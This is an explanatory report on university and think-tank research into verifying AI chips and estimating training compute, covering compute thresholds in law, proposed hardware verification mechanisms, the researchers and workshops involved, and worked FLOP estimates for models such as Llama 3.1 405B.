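# University research on verifying AI chips and accounting for training compute

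## What training compute is and why regulators look at it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Governments began to write it into law in 2023, partly because the most capable models have generally taken the most computation to build, and partly because the machines that do this computation are big, expensive and hard to hide. Legal duties based on training compute have little effect unless somebody can check the amount, because companies and foreign governments will not always want to report it honestly. Researchers at universities and think tanks have since tried to work out how an outsider could check it.

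### How the operations add up

A neural network, the type of model behind today's chatbots, is a very large set of numbers (its weights, or parameters) arranged in a fixed structure. To train it, a developer feeds it batches of data, much of it text from the internet. After each batch, a program makes a small adjustment to the weights, called an update, so that the network predicts the data better.

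The largest networks have too many weights to fit in one chip's memory, so developers split the weights across several AI chips, which are data-centre processors built for machine learning, such as Nvidia's H100. The chips compute each update together and must exchange results over fast links. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes runs in which hundreds or thousands of chips compute thousands or millions of updates over weeks or months. Gaming graphics cards can do the same arithmetic, but the links between them are slower, so they train large models inefficiently.

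The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second, and people new to the subject often confuse it with the total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an older chip than the H100, which can perform 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that rate it performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP in a week, and multiplying by the number of chips gives the total for a week-long run.

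Chips in a real training run operate below their peak speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) assume that an H100 achieves 30 per cent of its peak of 990 trillion FLOP/s. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need more than a year to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the first threshold to appear in law, and 40,000 chips would need a little over three months.

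Each use of a trained model is called an inference. Running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, but a popular service runs many copies. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90 per cent of its machine-learning work. A building full of busy AI chips is therefore quite likely not training anything, which makes it harder to find the buildings that are.

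### The vocabulary of checking

The operator, called the "prover" in the technical papers, is whoever controls the chips. The verifier is the regulator, foreign state or auditor who wants to check the operator. Shavit assumes an operator will break a rule only if it can still appear to comply, and most of the technical work is on ways to stop operators from hiding violations.

This report uses several terms from computer security. Firmware is the low-level software that controls a chip's hardware and runs beneath the user's programs. A hash is a short string that a public formula computes from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. An operator can therefore hand over the hash of a secret file without revealing anything about its contents, and cannot later substitute a different file. A cryptographic key is a secret number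 that lets its holder sign a message, so that others can confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. In attestation, a chip uses its own key to sign a statement about its identity, its firmware or the software it is running.

In Shavit's design, firmware occasionally hashes the part of a model in the chip's memory, and an inspector later compares the hash with the training runs the operator has declared. Shavit concedes that an operator with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation, so inspectors also check chips for signs of tampering.

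### Why compute and not something else

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from universities, research institutes and OpenAI, argue that compute matters to what a model can do. Their evidence is the scaling laws, which are experimental findings that a model's error on its training task falls smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters. Developers have acted on this by using more compute. The amount used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 and grew 350-million-fold over thirteen years, while the computation that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Most of the remaining growth came from spending on larger clusters.

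As of February 2024, no publicly known model had reached 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed that mark in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international evidence review on the law blog Inside Privacy.

The other claim is that governments can actually get hold of compute, because of four properties.

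Large-scale training compute is detectable because it requires data centres that draw a lot of power, and few are that large. In 2023 Amazon announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s that would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting storage, networking or cooling. Only about 140 data centres in the world then had a capacity above 100 megawatts. Power use can help a regulator find a large data centre, but it doesn't show what the machines inside are doing. Sastry and colleagues note that most large data centres hold general-purpose machines, and that some sites may lie underground or inside other industrial plants.

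Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever has the chip can keep other people from using it. Two users also cannot use the same capacity at the same time. But anyone can copy data and algorithms once they are public. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

Compute is also quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth, but can't measure a research team's talent in the same way.

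Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. In 2020 Taiwan's TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for these chips, and Nvidia has designed more than 90 per cent of data-centre graphics processors.

The ratings that Sastry and colleagues give to the inputs of AI development are judgements, not measurements, but they show the shape of the argument:

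| Input | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Quantifiability, as stated in the paper, is the weakest of the four properties. The paper says that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". That is reasonable for hardware, but the compute used to train a particular model is a different quantity, and the paper itself notes that methods for measuring it lack a full standard. A verifier may know exactly how many chips an operator owns and still be unable to tell whether they were used to train a model or to simulate the climate.

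Regulators also have a reason to look at training in particular, because a finished model is a file that its owner can publish or a thief can copy. Individual copies then run on so few chips that no regulator could find them all. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on how models are used cannot by themselves prevent the worst harms, and that a regulator needs some view of development, when a model's physical footprint is largest.

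### What the case concedes

Training compute is a rough proxy for risk, which is what regulators care about. Heim and Koessler explain that compute correlates with a model's error, error with its capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is loose. They want compute thresholds to serve only as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer examination. The precautions a developer must take would then depend on tests of the model itself. The filter spares small developers because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would cost about $70 million, at a rental rate they call rather optimistic, and Sastry and colleagues put the figure at no less than $100 million.

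Some dangerous models need very little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, roughly a hundredth or less of what GPT-4 took. Modifying an existing model can take even less compute. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one graphics processor. Rules about large clusters cover neither case, and Sastry and colleagues say that other policies will have to cover them.

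The approach also becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms reduce the operations needed for a given level of ability and better chips reduce the price of an operation. This matters most if a regulator is worried about a fixed capability, such as help with designing a pathogen, because more and more people will be able to reach it with hardware that nobody monitors. It matters less if the worry is whatever the most advanced model can do next, since that model will probably still need an enormous cluster for as long as scaling keeps producing better models.

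Developers now widely let a trained model use extra computation on each answer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This complicates the use of training compute as a measure, because a count of training operations does not include that extra computation.

The remaining objections are about harm and evasion. Reports on computing could expose private or commercial information, and a regulator that collects them becomes a target for spies. Power over compute could help governments suppress dissent or large firms shut out rivals. Buyers denied chips smuggle them, rent them abroad or eventually build their own supply chain. Sastry and colleagues propose to limit the damage by exempting consumer devices and small clusters. This would leave most chips alone, since they estimate that data-centre AI chips made up under 1 per cent of high-end chips produced in 2022, and about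 one in 400,000 of all chips. They disagree among themselves about which of the measures they describe would be desirable.

### Four questions

Most of the research since 2023 tries to answer one of four practical questions.

1. How much computation went into a model? An answer would let a regulator decide whether a threshold, and the duties attached to it, apply.
2. Where are the chips? An answer would let a regulator notice smuggled or undeclared hardware and know which sites to inspect.
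3. What are the chips running? An answer would let a regulator tell whether a data centre that claims to serve customers is in fact training a large model.
4. Is a declared training run the one that took place? An answer would let a regulator rely on a developer's account of its data and methods without taking the developer's word for it.

Even flawless proof that a declared run was genuine does not help if the operator also trained a forbidden model at a site it never disclosed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides verification into declared and undeclared uses of compute. For declared uses, the verifier must establish that the operator produced its models and their outputs as it claims, and that they have the properties the rules require. For undeclared uses, the verifier must account for the computing time of every known data centre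 and establish that there are no hidden ones.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes first locating the chips, then setting aside facilities too small for a large training run and checking what the remaining ones are doing. It acknowledges that distributed training complicates this plan, because several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out one large run together, even though none would be alarming alone.

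A verifier who has settled the other three questions still has to determine whether the run was genuine. Shavit points out that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in their code and data.

### Why 2023, and who is checking whom

Sastry and colleagues credit a 2018 paper by Tim Hwang as among the first to discuss compute as a possible means of controlling AI. Governments later started to act on the idea. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the chips most relevant to AI. Shavit, then at Harvard University, used those controls in a March 2023 paper to illustrate that without verification, a government cannot tell harmful uses of a chip from harmless ones and so withholds the chip from everyone in the country. He turned the general idea of using compute to control AI into a specific design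 and listed its unsolved technical problems. In October 2023, US Executive Order 14110 (since revoked) required companies to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the European Union's AI Act followed in 2024 with a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>.

Shavit had two settings in mind, with very different requirements for verification. The first is domestic oversight, in which a government checks companies on its own territory. It can require them to keep records, as it does for financial transactions, and can fine or prosecute those who lie. A method that catches most cheating may be good enough here, because legal penalties also deter cheating.

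Baker and colleagues argue that a government may refuse to restrain its own AI development if it cannot be sure that its rivals are doing the same, so an international agreement may depend on checks that work even against a state determined to conceal a violation. Such a state can have professional hackers attack the firmware or tamper with the chips before delivery. It will also guard military and commercial secrets from the inspectors. The START treaties are a precedent. Under them, Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in exchange for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

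The two settings also differ in whom the verifier has to trust. A US regulator might accept a signed statement from an American company's chip, but a Chinese verifier would want to know who else holds the signing key and whether the chipmaker has left a way to switch the reporting off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a domestic requirement might grow into an international check. The same problem arises there, because no international body will have watched the earlier chips being made. The paper proposes a new chip design that governments approve jointly, together with monitoring of the factories and a register of all powerful AI chips.

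## Which groups did the work, and how engineers and policy scholars were paired

Checking AI compute requires knowing how people attack chips and how export controls and arms treaties work, and few researchers know both. Since 2023, computer scientists, hardware engineers and policy researchers have pooled their knowledge in ways ranging from a lone author asking for comments to a paper with 33 authors. Universities produced much of this work. Think tanks and nonprofits also produced a large part, and some researchers belonged to both kinds of institution.

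### The university groups

University researchers' most visible contribution has been on how to check that a declared training run is the one that took place. In 2021 Nicolas Papernot's group at the University of Toronto and its collaborators proposed "proof of learning", a method for a developer to show that it did the work of training a model. Shavit, at Harvard, drew on it heavily for his own design. He then joined two Toronto researchers to look for ways to prove which data had produced a model, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023). Rechecking a run is harder because different types of chips give slightly different results for the same training program. At Stanford, the cryptographer Dan Boneh and two colleagues worked on this problem in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh,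 2024).

University work on measuring how much computation went into a model is mostly about counting rules and disclosure. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) proposed what a developer should include in its compute total. Stephen Casper did this work partly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and partly on his own time, Luke Bailey was at Stanford, and Tim Schreier worked for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. A larger team scores AI companies each year on what they publish, including their training compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) had eight authors, five at Stanford and the others at Berkeley, Princeton and MIT.

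Shavit's memory snapshots were an early university method for checking what chips are running. More recently, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), from the School of Mathematics and Statistics at the University of Melbourne, tested whether the current flowing into a chip can confirm that it is doing only the work its operator declared.

Universities contributed less directly to methods for locating the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites academic papers going back to 2001 on how to locate an ordinary internet host, several of which use the delay in its replies. For AI chips, it cites a 2024 report by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne. Aarne worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Policy researchers therefore saw a use in export control for a general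 technique that academics had developed.

Oxford's main role has been to organise the field. Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager, both of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, helped write the field's best-known research agenda and start its academic workshop.

### How the two sides worked together

Shavit wrote his 2023 paper alone but thanked twenty people for their advice, among them the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, the compute-policy researcher Lennart Heim and Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He took his assumption that operators cheat only when they can hide it from cryptography, where researchers call such a party a "covert adversary", and the comparison that motivates his design from nuclear policy. The same kinds of centrifuge make uranium for reactors and for bombs, depending on how long they run and how their owner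 arranges them, and since 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty has made international inspectors responsible for checking which use they serve. Shavit thought that AI chips posed the same problem and might allow the same kind of solution.

Shavit wrote his paper alone, which can keep a design coherent, but he had to set some problems aside, including how to stop a state from sabotaging chips before they reach their owner. He called this a major global issue beyond the scope of his paper.

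Hardware-security academics study attacks of this sort, and O'Gara and colleagues recruited several of them. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, held a workshop in August 2024 for people from hardware security, machine learning and policy. Ten of those who attended or organised it became co-authors. Three led the writing: Aidan O'Gara, a doctoral student at Oxford, Gabriel Kulp of the RAND Corporation, a large American policy research institute, and Will Hodgkins of the Center for AI Safety. James Petrie came from the Future of Life Institute. The other six were hardware-security academics at six universities:

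- Vincent Immler, Oregon State University
- Aydin Aysu, North Carolina State University
- Kanad Basu, University of Texas at Dallas
- Shivam Bhasin, Nanyang Technological University, Singapore
- Stjepan Picek, Radboud University, the Netherlands
- Ankur Srivastava, University of Maryland

The lines between the two groups were blurry even here, since Kulp was also a doctoral student at Oregon State, where Immler taught.

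The references include some of the engineers' earlier work. Immler had worked on a protective envelope for electronics that derives a secret key from its own manufacturing irregularities, so cutting it open destroys the key. Bhasin and Picek had helped to show that an eavesdropper can reconstruct a neural network from a chip's electromagnetic emissions. Both results are important if an operator has the chip in its own building and wants to defeat the monitoring. The collaboration produced a survey of possible mechanisms and a list of open research questions, but it didn't build any of the mechanisms.

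Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) tried to organise a much wider range of people in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. They use "technical AI governance" to mean technical analysis and tools that help people govern AI, and they arrange its unsolved problems in a grid. One side lists what is governed (data, compute, models and deployment), and the other lists what a governing body might need to do, such as assess a system, verify a claim about it or secure it against theft.

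Three of the four practical questions have an obvious place in this grid. It lists verifying a chip's location and classifying and verifying its work under compute, proof of learning under models, and verifying training data under data. The fourth question, how much computation went into a model, has no entry of its own, although answering it would depend on several of the other entries.

Reuel and colleagues also wrote a guide that points readers to problems suited to their training. It directs hardware engineers to chip location, workload verification and tamper resistance, for example, and cryptographers to several of the same problems. Policymakers get a two-page brief. This is a sensible way to recruit specialists unfamiliar with export regulations, because they can start on a problem without first learning why a government cares about it.

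The long author list is weaker evidence of agreement than it might appear, because contributors other than the two lead authors don't necessarily endorse the whole paper. Reuel and colleagues do not claim that the problems can be solved, and they warn against relying on technical fixes for what are often political disputes. Researchers can use an agenda of this kind to find problems to work on, but it gives a regulator little help in choosing between methods.

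Few policy researchers or mathematicians have a data-centre chip with a current probe clamped around its power cables. Amodo Design, a company that hosts instrumented chips for security research, has an Nvidia H200 set up this way. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used one of its H200s to try to distinguish training from other work. Simone Gargiulo was at Pivotal Research, which runs research fellowships and supported the project. Tom Kimpson also used an H200 at Amodo. His paper lists him at Melbourne and at MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), another fellowship programme.

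Kimpson had the same type of chip and probe, so he could adapt the earlier measurements and classifier to his own question and record 300 new traces following the earlier design for comparison. Researchers in this field rarely repeat someone else's experiment within months. But both papers rely on a single model of chip, and Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that they have not yet shown that their method works on others.

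### Workshops

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main academic meetings in AI, held its first workshop on technical AI governance in Vancouver in July 2025. Lisa Soder of the European think tank interface was one of the organisers. The think tank explained in *technical infrastructure for ai oversight* that the workshop was held because regulators and companies often lack the technical tools to carry out existing rules. It was meant to bring AI researchers together with people from governance institutions.

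Soder, Bucknall, Trager and Stanford's Anka Reuel, who had written *Open Problems* together, were four of the eight organisers of ICML's *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* (2025). The programme includes papers by O'Gara and his co-authors, Casper and his co-authors, and Boneh and three others. Cryptographers and policy researchers who normally publish in different places were therefore presenting to the same audience.

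The workshop returned in 2026, in Seoul. In *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, Soder and Wei justified the second edition by saying that the field still had no consistent venue of its own. Academics in particular need recognised places to publish if they are to build careers on a subject, and a one-day workshop at another field's conference only begins to meet that need.

The nonprofit FAR.AI held a conference in Washington in the summer of 2025, with two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), among its partners. More than 150 technical experts, researchers and policymakers attended, according to *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026). *Technical Innovations for AI Policy* lists a session by Trager on where to invest in verification and one by Bill Foster, a physicist and member of the US Congress,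 on regulation and confidential computing.

In May 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety sought out engineers by holding a verification workshop alongside the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference. FAR.AI reported in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended. *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* describes an intended audience ranging from cryptographers and hardware-security specialists to staff of philanthropic foundations that might fund the work.

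### What each side contributed

Policy scholars mostly supplied the reasons and precedents for checks. Mauricio Baker, for instance, had studied what AI treaties could learn from the verification of nuclear arms control. Before Baker published that work, Shavit used it to argue that governments could monitor chip factories much as inspectors monitor the production of nuclear fuel, with continuous video of the key machines.

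Arms control research also affected what Shavit asked of engineers. He cites Andrew Reddie's 2019 work at Berkeley for the point that the strictest possible verification can backfire by making states less likely to comply. Shavit therefore treats a method's cost as part of the problem, as well as its security, and notes that operators would accept an extra 1 per cent on top of their spending on training compute much more readily than an extra 20 per cent.

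In a 2024 RAND working paper that Gargiulo and Kulp cite, Kulp, Heim and others started from export law, looking for technical features that might exempt a chip from two categories of American export control. Chipmakers have a commercial reason to want such features. A company that cannot sell to a country today might be able to sell there if its chips could prove where they were or how their owners were using them.

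The engineers' main contribution was to ask how an operator would cheat. Policy scholars can easily assume that a chip's report is true, and it takes someone used to attacking systems to spell out what would make it false. Gargiulo and Kulp observe that the operator controls the software that reads out a chip's telemetry and could therefore invent readings or replay old ones. Their answer was to measure the current with a probe that belongs to the verifier.

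Engineers have also tested ideas that began as proposals on paper. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggested recording what permitted work looks like on a chip and then watching for departures from it. They listed several unknowns, including how stable such recordings would be over time. Kimpson found no earlier experiment that had tried the idea with measurements from outside the chip, so he ran one and measured four of the unknowns. This is probably the most productive documented exchange between policy and engineering, and it didn't require the two sides to write a paper together.

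### How much of it is university work

The affiliations on the papers give a first impression of which groups did the work. In the table, an author who lists a university counts as belonging to it, even if they also list another employer.

| Paper | Authors listing a university | Other organisations listed |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | 1 of 1 | None |
| Choi and colleagues | 3 of 3 | Vector Institute |
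| Srivastava and colleagues | 3 of 3 | None |
| Reuel and colleagues | 19 of 33 | Centre for the Governance of AI, IAPS, CNAS, Hugging Face and others |
| O'Gara and colleagues | 8 of 10 | RAND, Center for AI Safety, Future of Life Institute |
| Casper and colleagues | 2 of 3 | Future of Life Institute |
| Wan and colleagues | 8 of 8 | None |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 0 of 2 | Pivotal Research, Intelligence Security Laboratories |
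| Kimpson | 1 of 1 | MATS |

This overstates the universities' share of the work, because it leaves out reports that think tanks published themselves. The eight earlier works on verifying compute or building controls into chips that Gargiulo and Kulp cite in their introduction give a rough idea of how much is missing. Only Shavit's came from a university alone. Two, by O'Gara and colleagues and by Reuel and colleagues, had mixed authorship. RAND, CNAS and MIRI published four of the other five, and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the fifth. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, supplied many of the basic numbers, including the growth rate of training compute that O'Gara and colleagues use.

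MIRI was prominent at the 2026 workshop. Its *Summary* (2026) describes six papers from its Technical Governance Team, three of them on specific methods for checking how operators use chips. One of these, by Naci Cankaya, won the workshop's best-paper award. MIRI has also proposed an international agreement to restrict AI training. That advocacy is a reason to read its papers with care, though they do not simply support its case. Robi Rahman, for example, found that an operator could evade existing compute thresholds by spreading training over many small sites.

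Think tanks therefore helped create this field rather than taking it up from universities. Universities are strongest on proof of training, rules for counting compute, and hardware security. Think tanks wrote most of the proposals on what a government should want to verify and why. Doctoral students often connect the two, as Kulp did between RAND and Oregon State.

### Funding and movement of staff

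The papers disclose only some of their funding, but a few nonprofits appear repeatedly. The Future of Life Institute paid for the fellowships that supported Casper and Bailey, and it employed their co-author Schreier and O'Gara's co-author Petrie. Naci Cankaya writes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that the institute also initiated a workshop on verifying AI agreements. The Center for AI Safety organised the 2024 hardware workshop and co-hosted the one in 2026. O'Gara worked as AI programme officer at Longview Philanthropy, which funds work in this area, while doing his doctorate.

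Organisations already worried about advanced AI helped decide which questions researchers asked, though none of this shows that a sponsor influenced a result. A chipmaker or a sceptical government might have started with a different question, such as what the monitoring would cost customers. Some money comes from other sources, such as the British agency's commission and Bailey's second fellowship, which the software company SAP funds at Stanford.

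The recorded job moves are mostly between research organisations. Bucknall went from the Centre for the Governance of AI to Oxford, and by 2026 Kulp was at Intelligence Security Laboratories. The clearest case of a move to industry is Kevin Klyman, a lead author on the transparency index, who began a role in October 2025 at Google, one of the companies the index scores. Wan and colleagues state that they had settled all the scores before he started, that he took no further part, and that his co-author Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions.

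## How training compute is estimated

Developers don't always publish how much computation went into training a model, but there are two standard ways to estimate it. One is to add up the arithmetic the training required. The other is to calculate how much arithmetic the chips could have done while they were running. OpenAI used both in a 2018 analysis of well-known models, and *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) turned them into a procedure others could follow.

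### Counting the operations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process a token, the network multiplies incoming numbers by its weights and adds up the results. Each weight is used in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. This step, called the forward pass, ends with a prediction of the next token.

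The training program then works backwards through the network to find out how each weight should change. For each layer it calculates how the error depends on the layer's weights, and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, which it needs in order to continue to the layer before. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass did, so the backward pass costs about 4N per token. Changing the weights adds very little, because developers usually make one update for a large batch of tokens. For D training tokens, the total is:

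**Training compute ≈ (2 + 4) × N × D = 6ND**

The number of parameters, N, comes from the developer's description of the model. The amount of training data, D, is the size of the dataset multiplied by the number of times the developer goes through it. Developers choose both before training starts, so they can estimate the compute in advance. Heim and Koessler recommend this method to regulators.

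The formula is an approximation that can overestimate or underestimate compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a public database of AI models, works through the example of the original 2017 transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. A layer-by-layer count comes to 7.0 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, while the formula gives 9.6 × 10<sup>18</sup>, based on the model's 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion training tokens. Most of the difference comes from the formula counting about 62 million parameters in tables that convert tokens into numbers, even though looking up a row takes no arithmetic. These tables make up a much smaller share of a large model's parameters.

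The formula also omits some computation. In a transformer, attention compares each token with others in the same text, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. Some developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them during the backward pass. This adds another forward pass, which raises the formula's factor of 6 to 8. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) reproduces a formula for the training software Megatron-LM that uses the factor of 8. Another source of error is that some authors count a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, which halves the total.

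### Counting the hardware

The second method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

**Training compute ≈ number of chips × time × peak FLOP/s × utilisation**

Developers often report the number of chips and the training time together, as chip-hours or chip-days. The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet, but a chip has several peaks because it can process numbers faster when they are stored in fewer bits. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s with a 16-bit format called BF16 and 1,979 trillion with the 8-bit FP8. Data sheets may also show a higher speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips many zeros. The full version of the 2022 article, on Epoch AI's website, treats that speed as relevant only to inference.

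Utilisation, the share of peak performance that the chips achieve, is the hardest input to find. The 2022 article suggests assuming 30 per cent for large language models, while Epoch's current documentation gives a typical range of 30 to 50 per cent. Published values include 25 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 49 per cent for the largest of Meta's first Llama models.

Analysts fill in missing inputs with guesses. OpenAI reported that training one version of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. It did not report the number format or the utilisation, so Epoch assumes 16-bit numbers, which a large company was likely to use by then, and 30 per cent utilisation. This gives an estimate of 8.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP.

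Cloud companies can apply this method to their own customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) calls this "compute accounting" and points out that a customer's total use is an upper limit on any single training run. This holds even if the cloud company does not know what the chips were doing.

### One model estimated both ways

Meta published nearly everything needed to apply both methods to Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The model card, a summary that accompanies the model, gives 30.84 million H100-hours.

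| | Counting operations | Counting hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Published inputs | 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 30.84 million chip-hours |
| Other inputs | 6 FLOP per parameter per token | 989 trillion FLOP/s peak, 40 per cent utilisation |
| Calculation | 6 × (405 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15.6 × 10<sup>12</sup>) | (30.84 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 3,600 seconds) × (989 × 10<sup>12</sup>) × 0.40 |
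| Result | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |

The first result matches the figure in Meta's paper. The second is 16 per cent higher, even though 40 per cent is within the 38 to 43 per cent that Meta measured at different stages of training.

Attention probably explains part of the gap. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)*, a set of instructions for timing the same model, gives a fuller count that includes attention. This count is about 9 per cent higher than the shortcut's for texts of 8,192 tokens, the length Meta used for most of the training. Applying that increase to all 15.6 trillion tokens raises the first estimate to 4.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

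Lost time probably explains some of the remaining difference between the two estimates. The run used up to 16,000 chips, and a fault in one of them could force the whole job to restart. Meta's engineers recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days. They still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training, but the model card's chip-hours may include the time they lost. If 10 per cent was lost, the hardware estimate falls to about 4.0 × 10<sup>25</sup>. It is then the lower of the two corrected estimates, which are less than 5 per cent apart.

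Meta trained the model on about 800 billion tokens of longer texts near the end, and its paper doesn't make clear whether the 15.6 trillion tokens include these. Texts in this stage reached 131,072 tokens, and at that length NVIDIA's formula gives more than twice as many operations per token as it does for the shorter texts used earlier. The model card also doesn't separate the main training from the later fine-tuning, in which Meta taught the model to follow instructions.

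Heim and Koessler argue that such details are not critical, because the compute used for the largest runs has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 16 per cent gap amounts to about six weeks of growth. Their argument is fair for anyone studying trends, but less reassuring for a developer close to a legal threshold, whose model might be above it by one method and below it by the other.

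The close agreement also depends on Meta having published its utilisation. In NVIDIA's own tests of the model on 576 to 2,304 H100s, utilisation was 54 to 55 per cent. An analyst using that figure would have estimated about 5.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, while keeping the 40 per cent but wrongly assuming that training used 8-bit numbers would have given 8.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, more than twice Meta's figure.

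### Models that use only some of their parameters

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so every token passes through essentially all of its parameters. Other developers use a mixture of experts, which divides parts of the network into many smaller networks, called experts. A small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. The remaining experts do no arithmetic on that token, so N in the formula should be the number of active parameters, meaning those used for each token.

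The formula counts only the parameters that are active for each token. Trinity Large, an open model, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, reports that the model was trained on 17 trillion tokens using 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters in the formula would give 4.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about 31 times as much, and would wrongly put the model above the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. A verifier therefore needs to know how many experts each token uses, as well as the size of the model file.

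### Where larger errors come from

The errors in the Llama example are small because Meta disclosed so much. Other developers may say only that training took "months" or used "trillions" of tokens, which could mean two trillion or twenty trillion. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model for a week on one V100, but not the numerical precision they used or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix circuits. According to Epoch's documentation, these omissions make the compute estimate uncertain by a factor of four.

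Lower precision also complicates estimates, because it makes training faster and cheaper without changing the number of operations. At the speeds NVIDIA measured on 576 chips, training on a trillion tokens would take 98 days with 16-bit numbers and 62 days with 8-bit ones. Epoch counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. This keeps the counting simple, but training runs with equal totals can require quite different amounts of hardware and money.

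If a developer publishes almost nothing about a model, Epoch can estimate its training compute from its test scores. For each of many tests, Epoch fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that would match the unknown model's score. This works only if the unknown model's developer was about as efficient as the others. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. An estimate from test scores would probably be too low for a model like that.

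Estimates from test scores are also of limited use to a regulator. Governments use compute as an early sign of what a model might be able to do, so estimating compute from the model's test scores adds nothing that the tests haven't already shown. Epoch itself advises researchers to leave these estimates out of any study of how scores depend on compute.

The formulas also describe only one training run, and developers use a lot of computation outside it. To choose the right size for its largest model, Meta first trained a series of small ones, with budgets from 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Other companies spend far more on experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models and the rest to experiments, synthetic data and other research.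 A cloud company's upper bound on the compute in a customer's largest run could therefore easily be ten times too high.

Synthetic data is text that one model generates to train another. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or about 2 FLOP for each active parameter of the generating model. The formula leaves out this compute because D counts only the tokens that the new model trains on.

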